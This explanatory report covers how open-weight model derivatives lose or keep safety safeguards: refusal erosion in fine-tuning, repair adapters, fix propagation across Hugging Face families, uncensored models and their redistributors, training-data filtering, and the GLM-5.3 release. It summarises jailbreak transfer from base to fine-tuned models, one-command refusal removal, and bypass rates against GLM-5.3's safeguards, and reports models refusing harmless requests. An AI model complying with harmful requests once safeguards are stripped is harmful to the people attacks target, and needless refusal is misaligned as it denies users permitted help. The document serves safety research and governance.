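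The adapter also made some models worse, which the averages don't show. Seven of the 20 models lost between 0.8 and 2.8 points on the mean of the four measures. One of them, the Llama derivative Vikhr-Instruct, lost 1.8 points, but it gained 0.5 when Han and Takahashi recalculated the directions with everyday instructions as the harmless prompts. A different version of the adapter raised the Qwen3-1.7B derivatives' resistance to cyber misuse by 26.8 points but worsened their scores by 21.8 points on needless refusals and 12.8 on general ability. For the small Llama models, an older method called RESTA did as well as the adapter on average and slightly reduced needless refusals.

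The size of the safety gain is also uncertain. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. The 8.5-point gain on Llama-3.2-1B disappears when either of two of these judges scores the answers alone. Han and Takahashi treat their figures as showing the direction of the effect, not its exact size, and they did not test the patched models against attackers who adapt their prompts. They recommend testing each model with and without the adapter before release, and using the adapter untested only where the stakes are low or as a stopgap. The same technique in reverse removes refusals, so they plan to control who can get the files.

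### What a fine-tuner can do during training

A fine-tuner can try to prevent the loss of safeguards instead of repairing it. The simplest way is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. In 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made Llama models much safer. With too many safety examples, the models began refusing harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

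A lower learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights less, may also help. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose once the rate went above 0.00005. But a low rate does not guarantee that safeguards survive. Cao and colleagues used 0.00002 when they changed all the weights of two models, and those models lost more of their tendency to refuse than the ones they trained with adapters.

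Other methods alter the training itself. SafeGrad, for example, adjusts each training step to reduce its conflict with safe behaviour. In Seth and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 80.3% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, 51.9% after ordinary training on law, and 93.6% after training with this kind of protection. The protected model also scored 10 points higher on a law exam than the unprotected one. These are single runs, and the refusal score counts only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score very well. Seven other methods did little better than ordinary fine-tuning and failed to carry over between model families. One of them was Lisa, which alternates between safety examples and the user's own data.

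Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the trade-offs of SafeLoRA more closely. This method compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training, then corrects an adapter where it departs too far from the safe direction. On Llama-3.1-8B trained for maths, the safest setting cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. Another setting kept accuracy at 67.8% with 3.2% harmful answers, but a fine-tuner would have to try several settings and measure both safety and accuracy to find it. On Qwen3-8B trained for science, even the safest setting produced a less accurate and slightly more harmful model than ordinary fine-tuning. SafeLoRA also needs the weights from before the safety training, which some developers don't publish.

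### Who has to retest

These experiments show that a developer's test results can be badly wrong for a version of the model that has had a few more hours of training. Seth and colleagues conclude that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage. That person has the training data and can rerun the training with a safeguard. Someone who downloads the fine-tuned model can only repair it afterwards, often without knowing what caused the problem.

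Retesting can start with a check that takes little compute. Cao and colleagues' probe can rank several fine-tuned versions of a model by how much their refusals have weakened, without generating any answers. It can't measure how often a version will comply with harmful requests, so the chosen version still needs a full test. That test should include both harmful and harmless requests, and situations specific to the product, as the loan assistant case showed.

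A company already testing a model for its own product can add these checks fairly easily, but a hobbyist who publishes an adapter may not be able to. People then build on the hobbyist's version, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the gap between the model someone tested and the model people use grows with each generation.

### What model cards tell the next user

People who download a derivative depend largely on its model card to learn whether anyone retested it. Han and Takahashi's search suggests that the card will rarely help. Of the 2,688 small derivatives they collected, only 147, or about 5%, had cards that documented any safety aim or measure. For Llama-3.1-8B, 324 of 3,353 did, or about 10%. A keyword search screened the cards and a language model read those that passed, so the counts may miss some. The counts also include cards that announce the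 removal of refusals, so the share that report an actual safety test must be smaller, though nobody appears to have counted it.

Popular models look better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found safety sections for 75% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Many of these sections only warn that the model may produce harmful content, without describing how anyone tested it or what failed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 65% of a sample of 100 cards mentioned safety evaluation, but seldom in depth. Neither sample was limited to derivatives.

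Fine-tuners also need to know what went into the model they start from. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, only 14% of which had disclosed training data. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list a model's ancestors, the source of its safety training and its test results.

Such a card would have to report tests on the derivative itself, because a developer's intention to make a model safer is a poor guide to whether it is. One of the Llama derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested had been trained on a content-safety dataset, as its card stated, but it scored 14 points lower on safety than Meta's original. Vikhr-Instruct, whose card did not mention safety, scored six points higher.

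## Do fixes reach the models already derived from a flawed one?

Existing fine-tuned and quantised versions of a flawed model keep the old weights until somebody rebuilds them. Hugging Face's records give a rough idea of how many people would have to do this and how hard they would be to find.

### The family tree

Hugging Face hosted 2,942,466 public models by mid-2026, according to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). Users created 1,145,805 of these in 2025, more than 3,000 a day. Only 97,940 of the hosted models (about 3%) had more than 100 downloads.

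In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the parent models that uploaders declared. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct children, five of them fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, but the family still grew to 147 models over five generations. The longest chains on the site ran to nearly 40 generations. Chains that long are unusual, but the researchers' counts imply that about a fifth of fine-tuned models came from another fine-tuned model.

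Most new derivatives come from a few families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight models and found that 69% of the derivatives added in February 2026 came from Alibaba's Qwen family and 11% from Meta's models. It left out quantised copies and anything with five downloads or fewer. A flaw in a popular Qwen model could therefore affect many derivatives. But Qwen3 alone comes in 66 versions, and repairing one does not fix models built on the others.

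Many people also get their models from a redistributor instead of the developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranked publishers by downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. lmstudio-community, a group that republishes other developers' models in compressed form, came first with 16.4%, and DeepSeek came second with 9.6%.

All these family trees depend on what uploaders choose to declare. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face's field for a model's parent is optional and unverified. They cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site have no declared parent. Developers trained some of those models from scratch, so the figure doesn't show how many derivatives are missing from the trees.

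When the parent field is missing, the model card sometimes identifies the parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 derivatives with the parent field removed. A simple program that looked for model names in the card's text found the right parent for 54.3% of them. But cards get less informative as models get further from the original. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

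### Why a repair stays where it is

Fine-tuning usually saves a complete new set of weights, so if the developer later corrects the base model, the models already derived from it don't change. By contrast, a program that accepts a range of library versions can pick up a fixed one the next time somebody builds it.

An adapter needs the base model each time someone runs it, but its author trained it for one exact set of weights. Developers usually publish a corrected model under a new name, so the adapter keeps loading the old one. If a developer instead replaced the files under the old name, some adapters would run on weights they were never tested with, and might work badly or undo the fix.

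To pass on a repair, the author of a fine-tuned model has to:

1. find out that a repaired base exists;
2. repeat the fine-tuning on it, with the original data and settings;
3. test the result for both safety and the intended task;
4. publish the new version and get redistributors and users to switch to it.

If the author of a derived model has lost interest, other people can seldom rebuild it from the repaired weights. Among the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, Erfan and colleagues found datasets listed for 39% and training settings for 25%. A program collected this information and may have missed some, and outsiders cannot always download a listed dataset. Quantised copies are easier to replace, since anyone with the repaired weights can compress them again without the training data.

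There may be a shortcut for fine-tuned models. Let $W_0$ be the flawed base's weights, $W_1$ the repaired base's and $D$ the derivative's. If all three have the same architecture, someone could calculate

$$D' = D + (W_1 - W_0)$$

which adds the developer's repair to the derivative without repeating the fine-tuning. People who merge models already do similar arithmetic. But the repair and the fine-tuning may have changed the same weights in conflicting ways, so each result needs its own tests, as models with Han and Takahashi's safety adapter do.

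### An example with 300 derivatives

Suppose a flawed base model has 100 fine-tuned versions, and redistributors have published two quantised copies of each, making 300 derivatives in total. The developer releases a repaired base, and 20% of the fine-tuners rebuild their models on it. Redistributors then update half of the quantised copies of those 20 models. The fix has now reached 20 fine-tuned models and 20 quantised copies, or 13% of the 300 derivatives.

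In general, if each fine-tuned model has $k$ quantised copies, a share $r$ of fine-tuners rebuild, and redistributors refresh a share $q$ of the rebuilt models' copies, the share of derivatives with the fix is

$$\frac{r(1+kq)}{1+k}$$

The number of fine-tuned models cancels out. The rates in the example are assumptions, not measurements, so it is worth seeing what happens when they change:

| Fine-tuners who rebuild | Copies of rebuilt models refreshed | Derivatives with the fix |
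|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 40 of 300 (13%) |
| 20% | 100% | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| 40% | 50% | 80 of 300 (27%) |
| 100% | 50% | 200 of 300 (67%) |

The share of derived models with the fix cannot exceed the share of fine-tuners who rebuild, however diligent the redistributors are. The fix is less likely to reach models further down a chain. A model fine-tuned from another fine-tuned model gets it only if both fine-tuners rebuild in turn. If each has a 20% chance of rebuilding, independently of the other, the chance that the fix arrives is 4%, and one generation further down it is 0.8%.

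The formula counts models, not users. If the 20 rebuilt models were the most popular ones, far more than 13% of users might be able to get the fix. But the example also assumes that the repair survives the new fine-tuning, which often weakens safeguards. If a quarter of the rebuilt models and their copies lost the repair, only 30 of the 300 derivatives would still have it.

### Who finds out, and how long it takes

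Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had been able to trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Respondents most often blamed undocumented base models and information scattered across several websites. Between 5% and 7% of those invited took part, and they were probably more interested in the subject than those who did not respond, so tracing may be even rarer.

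The researchers also asked what people do when they suspect a flaw in a base model. Users and publishers both mostly test how their own model or application behaves, instead of systematically tracing dependencies. This is sensible for a single model, because a test can show whether the flaw survived fine-tuning. But people can do it only if they have heard about the flaw and know what to test for. Few users seem to worry about depending on a base model that nobody maintains. When asked for their three main concerns, 9.5% of users chose it, compared with 22% of publishers.

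No study appears to have timed how long a safety repair takes to reach derivatives. The nearest measurement comes from *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025), which covers 325 model families with code on GitHub and models on Hugging Face. Activity on Hugging Face lagged activity on GitHub by an average of 15.82 days. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites overlapped little, and often one site was inactive while work continued on the other.

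One project published an Indonesian language model on Hugging Face in June 2020, and its developers kept editing the code on GitHub through July and August. The Hugging Face page didn't change until 22 September, when it received only some of the edits.

The 15.82-day figure measures only when people were active on each site, not whether any particular change on one reached the other. The changes were also mostly to code, documentation and configuration, not safety fixes. Still, both copies belong to the same project. Someone outside the project who fine-tuned the model would first have to notice a change, so safety fixes are unlikely to reach other people's derivatives faster.

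### Unsafe files

Better data exist for one kind of flaw, model files that can run code when someone opens them. Many older models use the pickle format, which can contain code as well as weights. A newer format, safetensors, stores weights without code. Hugging Face displays warnings from outside security companies that scan for unsafe files.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 models that one of these companies, Protect AI, had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of them named in public code, at 21,313 places in 5,040 GitHub repositories. These totals overstate the danger somewhat, because the most frequently named model was a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for testing. But when they looked more closely at 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that mattered for its flaw, the relevant protection was missing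 or switched off in 553. They did not run the programs, and automatic scanners make mistakes, so these are counts of possible exposure rather than actual attacks.

People had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models to produce 419 declared derivatives, of which 43 (10%) were also flagged. Of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Most flagged models therefore don't seem to have inherited the problem. This is probably because someone who opens a malicious file may run its hidden code, but then saves the fine-tuned weights in a new file, which normally doesn't include that code.

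The choice of file format passes more easily to derived models. One flagged sentiment classifier had 24 fine-tuned children. Four used safetensors, and the other 20 kept the older format. The scanner had not checked most of them, which suggests that 43 is an undercount.

Replacing an old file format is one of the easiest repairs to a derivative, because its author only has to convert the file, not retrain the model. Yet only four of the 24 children (17%) had the safer format. That is close to the 20% in the example above, but it comes from a single family, and some of the four may have the safer format only because their authors used software that saves in it by default.

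### Jailbreaks on a base and its derivatives

Derivatives should inherit harmful behaviour more often than hidden code, because the behaviour comes from the weights and a derivative keeps most of what is in them. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research showing that fine-tuning barely changes the overall direction of a model's weights, treated as one long list of numbers. Compression also changes the weights very little.

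*One Leak Away* (2025) examines this with an attack on a fine-tuned model, where the attacker can study the public base model but not the fine-tuned one. The researchers first trained a classifier to predict whether a jailbreak that works on the base will also work on models fine-tuned from it. The attacker then writes a jailbreak for the base and uses the classifier's predictions to revise it until it is likely to work on the fine-tuned models too.

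The researchers showed that such a classifier is possible. Some jailbreaks that work on the base model also work on the derivative and others don't, and the base's internal numbers can help predict which do. A jailbreak that works on both may not be inherited, since it might also work on unrelated models. A researcher would have to try it on some of those to find out.

Publishing the details of a repaired jailbreak creates something like a patch gap, because anyone can try the old prompt on derivatives that nobody has rebuilt from the repaired model. Hugging Face's page for the base model lists many of these derivatives. Keeping the prompt secret would make such attacks harder, but fine-tuners also need it to test their own models.

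### Signatures stop at the first change

Digital signatures can help users check whether they have the developer's repaired model. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints. If anyone changes a file, its fingerprint no longer matches. OpenSSF has published a standard for signing models this way, and NVIDIA uses it for the models in its catalogue. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators who download models have to arrange the checks themselves. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign of such checks in the common patterns they extracted from 817 code repositories.

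A signature covers only the files that the developer signed. Every change to a model requires a new signature, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes. A redistributor can sign a quantised copy, but that signature shows only who published the copy, not whether it was made from the repaired weights or the flawed ones.

An outsider could check this by repeating the compression and comparing the two files. This works well for ordinary software. More than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, come out identical when rebuilt in a test. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether compressed models would pass, using the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers. Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded enough information for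 an outsider to reproduce the file exactly.

That result overstates the problem, because the original weights and any data used to guide the compression were available for 148 of the 198. Nobody had recorded how the compression program had been built, which can slightly change its arithmetic. In a trial on four of the repositories, the information on the model cards wasn't enough to reproduce any of the main compressed files. After Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details, seven of eight files matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor.

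They also found one setting that made the program produce identical files on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If redistributors used it and published their recipes, anyone could check that a quantised copy came from the repaired base. This would confirm only the copy's origin, not its safety, because a developer can also sign a flawed model, and an exact copy would have the same flaws.

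### Ingredient lists and warnings

An AI bill of materials, like a software bill of materials for a program, is a machine-readable list of a model's components, including its base model, datasets and licence. If every derivative had an accurate one that named the exact version of its base, a hub could use a single search to find all the models that needed rebuilding.

Few developers seem to publish these lists. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues write that the lists are not yet widely used, and about 14% of each group in their survey used any tool for tracing a model's ancestry. Erfan and colleagues had to generate the lists themselves, from the public pages of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The lists scored an average of 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.7. They always included the basic fields needed to identify a model, but on average only about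 20% of the information that belongs in a model card. Only 211 models had a description that the researchers considered meaningful. A field counts toward the score even if it is filled in wrongly.

Even a complete list is of limited use without a catalogue of known flaws to check it against. Software has the CVE system, but Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, found no standard public equivalent for models, so they searched user discussions for complaints. They found 325 issues for about 109,000 models, compared with 1,229 for fewer than 9,000 software libraries. The difference probably reflects how people report and record flaws more than how many there are.

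Hugging Face's scanning is much more widespread than signatures or ingredient lists because it requires no work from model authors. By April 2025, Protect AI had carried out four million scans covering 1.4 million repositories. But the resulting warnings concern unsafe files, not harmful behaviour, and appear only on the flagged model's page. Somebody looking at a derivative may see no warning, and a program that downloads the flagged model automatically never displays the page.

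Nguyen and colleagues suggest that download tools should warn people or ask for approval before they fetch a flagged model. They also propose machine-readable records of model flaws that hubs could pass along to derivatives. A notice about harmful behaviour should probably recommend retesting the derivative rather than declare it unsafe, since fine-tuning may have removed the flaw or made it worse.

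### Finding a model's parents in its weights

When a model declares no parent, its weights may still reveal one. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool, modelDNA, that reads small samples from the same positions in two models and measures how closely they match. If $x$ and $y$ are the two lists of sampled weights, one of its main measures is

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

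which is close to 1 for near-copies and close to 0 for unrelated models. A quantised copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool needs to read only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection.

It can also estimate what went into a merged model. Merging usually combines the parents' weights in fixed proportions, so a sample from the merged model is roughly

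$$y \approx \alpha_1x_1+\alpha_2x_2+\dots \qquad \text{with } \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\dots=1$$

where each $x_i$ is a sample from one parent and $\alpha_i$ is that parent's share. The tool looks for the shares that fit best. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. This could help after a repair, because a merged model may have one flawed parent and one sound one.

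In a test on 15 real models, modelDNA correctly identified the parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and it made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. However, the test was small and was run by the tool's makers. Their reference collection has only 37 base models, and someone can disguise a model's weights to hide its origin. The tool also can't detect a model that was trained on another model's answers without copying its weights.

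*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a related program that predicts missing entries on a model's page, such as whether the model was made by fine-tuning or compression. This would help a hub separate derivatives that need retraining from those that only need to be compressed again.

The main difficulty for safety maintenance is telling versions of the same base apart. A model fine-tuned from Mistral-7B can match versions 0.1 and 0.3 so closely that modelDNA reports a tie. A repaired base may differ even less from the flawed one it replaces. The tool could then show that a derivative belongs to an affected family, but somebody would still have to test the derivative for the flaw.

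## What can be done about copies whose safeguards were removed on purpose?

Some people deliberately remove a model's safeguards and release the resulting derivative, usually calling it an uncensored model. A fine-tuner who accidentally weakened a model's refusals may welcome a repair, but people who download an uncensored model want it without safeguards and have no reason to restore them.

Open-source software is a poor guide to this problem because its advisories, version numbers and automatic updates all depend on users who want the fix. When PHP's maintainers published their fixes in October 2026, website owners had good reason to want them, because an intruder would have damaged their own sites. The harm from an uncensored model falls mostly on other people, such as whoever receives a phishing email it has written. Pirated software is a closer comparison, since someone who has removed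 a program's copy protection won't install an update that restores it.

People also remove safeguards for legitimate reasons. OpenAI and Thinking Machines did so when testing their own models before release. Security testers may need a model that will write attack code. Anthropic offers vetted organisations a model called Mythos, which Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen describe as Claude Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards removed. Anthropic can withdraw access from a customer who misuses Mythos, but nobody can do that once someone has downloaded an uncensored model.

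### How many there are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the most detailed count. 10a Labs, a company that researches AI security and misuse, searched Hugging Face for 55 terms associated with such models, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. This produced 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30% as false matches.

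That left 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand, so its error rate is unknown. A model may also be less compliant than its maker claims. 10a Labs cites an earlier study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had already counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. The number has not fallen since then. The two studies define the term differently:

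| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as uncensored | Any model without adequate safeguards | A model whose safeguards someone removed on purpose |
| Base models that never had safeguards | Included | Left out |
| Merges and compressed copies | Part of the main total | Separate totals |
| How the researchers found them | Declared links to known uncensored models and datasets | Keyword search, then sorting by GPT-5 |
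| Check on accuracy | All 84 models in a random sample lacked safeguards | None |
| Main total | 11,598 | 3,471 originals |

The most downloaded model in the 2025 count, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model released without safeguards. Combining 10a Labs' originals, copies and merges would give a total of 12,182. This is close to the 2025 figure, but partly by coincidence, because the studies cover different periods and kinds of model. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of maintenance, since a base model without safety training has no safeguards to restore.

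Making an uncensored model used to require some knowledge of how language models work internally. In late 2025, a free tool reduced the job to a single command. Makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

The tool probably doesn't account for the whole increase. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026. At the average rate, that leaves about 155 a month from other methods, still well above the earlier 89 a month. The tool may have produced some of those too, because 21% of all originals had no indication of the method used.

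10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, a category that covers tools for hacking, fraud and malware as well as content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could serve harmless or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group overall, at 37%. These figures count published code regardless of how much anyone uses it, and they exclude private tools.

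### Why deleting a page leaves the model available

Hugging Face can delete an uncensored model's page, but Lin and colleagues write that it acts only when a user reports a model. By then, other people may have copied it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, and one maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 compressed copies. Users can also install models with one command from Ollama's own registry. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had spread to other hosting platforms. Even if every platform deleted a model, downloaded copies would remain.

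Makers and redistributors of uncensored models are mostly different people. There are more than a thousand of each, and only 24% of makers also republish models in compressed form. Most makers (61%) published only one uncensored model, but three redistributors account for 52% of the compressed copies. The largest published 2,905, takes requests from the public, and has automated part of the work. The second published 936, choosing models whose descriptions contained words that suggested they were uncensored. The third published 364 through a service that has converted more than 26,000 models.

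A hub could therefore affect far more copies by dealing with these three accounts than by pursuing a thousand makers. It could ask the accounts to stop converting uncensored models, or it could leave those models out of its search results. Closing the accounts would be cruder, because closing the third would also remove tens of thousands of other files, including compressed copies of many ordinary models.

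The effect might not last, because the three accounts are large mainly through automation and convenience. Compressing a model takes little skill, so somebody else could take over. The second account has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says that the account's 936 models persist as copies elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many it found or how easy they were to get. Tracking those models could help researchers learn whether removing a large redistributor reduces use or merely sends people to the next one, which nobody yet knows.

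There is some evidence that convenience affects how many people build on these models. Developers published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the removal tool appeared, so a larger supply of models can't have started it. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, which had made installation easier. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. A single family of uncensored models, available in Ollama's registry, powers 30% of the applications.

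If 10a Labs is right about the cause, Ollama could probably reduce casual use by dropping that family or making it harder to install, but determined criminals would take the extra steps. A hub would also have to decide what to do about companies that sell uncensored models openly. One of them, Venice.ai, commissioned a model from a well-known maker, and redistributors published 73 more versions of it.

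### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can't make people keep a safeguard, but it can try to make the model less dangerous without one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on biological weapons risks. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and others on data without text on biological threats.

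A program first picked out documents containing terms typical of the subject. A small classifier then decided which of those to remove, so that most ordinary biology could stay in. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about biological threats, but about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

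The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still resisted learning the material after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. Removing a model's refusals only gives an attacker access to information the model already contains, so an attacker with a filtered model also has to train it on the missing subject.

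Filtering training data, unlike patching a released model, doesn't require anyone downstream to install anything. Every derivative, including quantised and uncensored copies, starts without the knowledge that was filtered out.

Filtering the training data also has serious limits. A developer can't apply the filter to a model it has already released, and must train a new one. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or a search tool found it, so the protection is weaker for a model with access to the web. The largest attack used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, and a group with enough money and the right documents could mount a larger one. Thinking Machines considers filtering promising but unproven. It warns that a capable model might work out what the filter removed, and that dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge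 may be too hard to separate.

Hacking skills are probably harder to leave out of a model than dangerous biology knowledge. Thinking Machines points out that dangerous biology depends partly on specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, which a model learns from particular documents. Finding a flaw in a program requires many of the same skills as writing or repairing one.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the rest may have come from better programming and reasoning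 in general. The scores don't show how much fine-tuning would restore the lost skill, which matters because the weights are public and anyone can fine-tune them.

Filtering also doesn't stop attackers from choosing other models. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* that month, Lambert (2026) and Florian Brand discussed why the model had a mixed reception despite excellent benchmark results, and whether people would adopt it. An attacker who found the model poor at hacking could download GLM-5.3 instead.

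### Opening a model in stages

Thinking Machines suggests widening access to a model gradually. A developer might first let a small group use it over the internet, then let the public use it under monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. Security teams could use the early stages to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and vetted researchers could study the model's internal workings.

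Another possible stage is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data but the weights stay on the developer's computers. Customers get much of the benefit of open weights, while the developer can still watch for misuse and withdraw access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage. Thinking Machines has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or how to measure whether defenders are ready, but it plans to publish a more detailed framework.

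Thinking Machines released Inkling because it judged that the model added little to the existing risk. This is a practical standard, because holding back a model achieves little if attackers can download an equally dangerous one. But each release can make the next easier to justify. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, any company could publish a model equally capable of hacking and truthfully say that it added little risk. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

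### The test case of GLM-5.3

Z.AI publicly attempted a staged release in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because it considered the model highly capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, it would test and strengthen its controls and give selected security partners access.

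In ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said Z.ai was the first Chinese lab that they knew of to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying open weights. Concordia has written a risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral observer.

A two-week head start is short, since PHP's maintainers needed ten weeks for their fix and many of Project Glasswing's findings went unpatched for months. It might help Z.AI's partners protect their own systems, but it does little for people waiting for a volunteer to write a patch.

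Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so people who run their own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes the same point about the previous model, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

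Anthropic examined GLM-5.3's safeguards a month after the model's weights came out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers conclude that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards and significantly increased what attackers can do, though they say defenders can benefit from it too.

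This conclusion suits Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and had restricted access to Mythos. The comparison with Claude is also uneven, because Anthropic can enforce filters on its own servers.

Better refusal training would have stopped some unskilled users, but others could have removed it or downloaded a copy from someone who had. The bypass rates therefore measure how little effort misuse takes at first. How much harm a determined attacker could do depends on the model's capability, for which there is evidence from several testers:

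| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attempts that produced a working attack | 50 of 410 | 56 for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Z.AI | Finding and confirming security flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% for Mythos 5 |
| Z.AI | Turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% for Mythos 5 |
| Z.AI | Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 for Mythos 5 |
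| Irregular, an AI security firm | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | Its best result for an open-weight model |

The first row comes from Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the three Z.AI results from Baptista and Chen, and the last row from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview but was clearly behind the newer Mythos 5 at building attacks.

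The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own assessment on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues cite its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI sells no models, but it is part of a government that competes with China in AI. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the previous model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and security were mixed.

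Z.AI states on its *GLM-5.3* page at Hugging Face that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during later training. But Axios reports that Z.AI deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise on cyber tasks, so only the speed of the improvement could have surprised the company.

This history also shows a limit of filtering the original training data. Every gain over GLM-5.2 came from later training, so a developer worried about hacking would also have to restrict what the model practises. Z.AI could have published a version without the cyber practice, though general programming training might have produced some of the same skill.

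### Was the harm overstated?

By 6 October the weights had been public for more than a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that existing trends would have accelerated without a sudden leap in danger. In his view, people who warned of crippling harm had made a testable prediction and were likely to be wrong.

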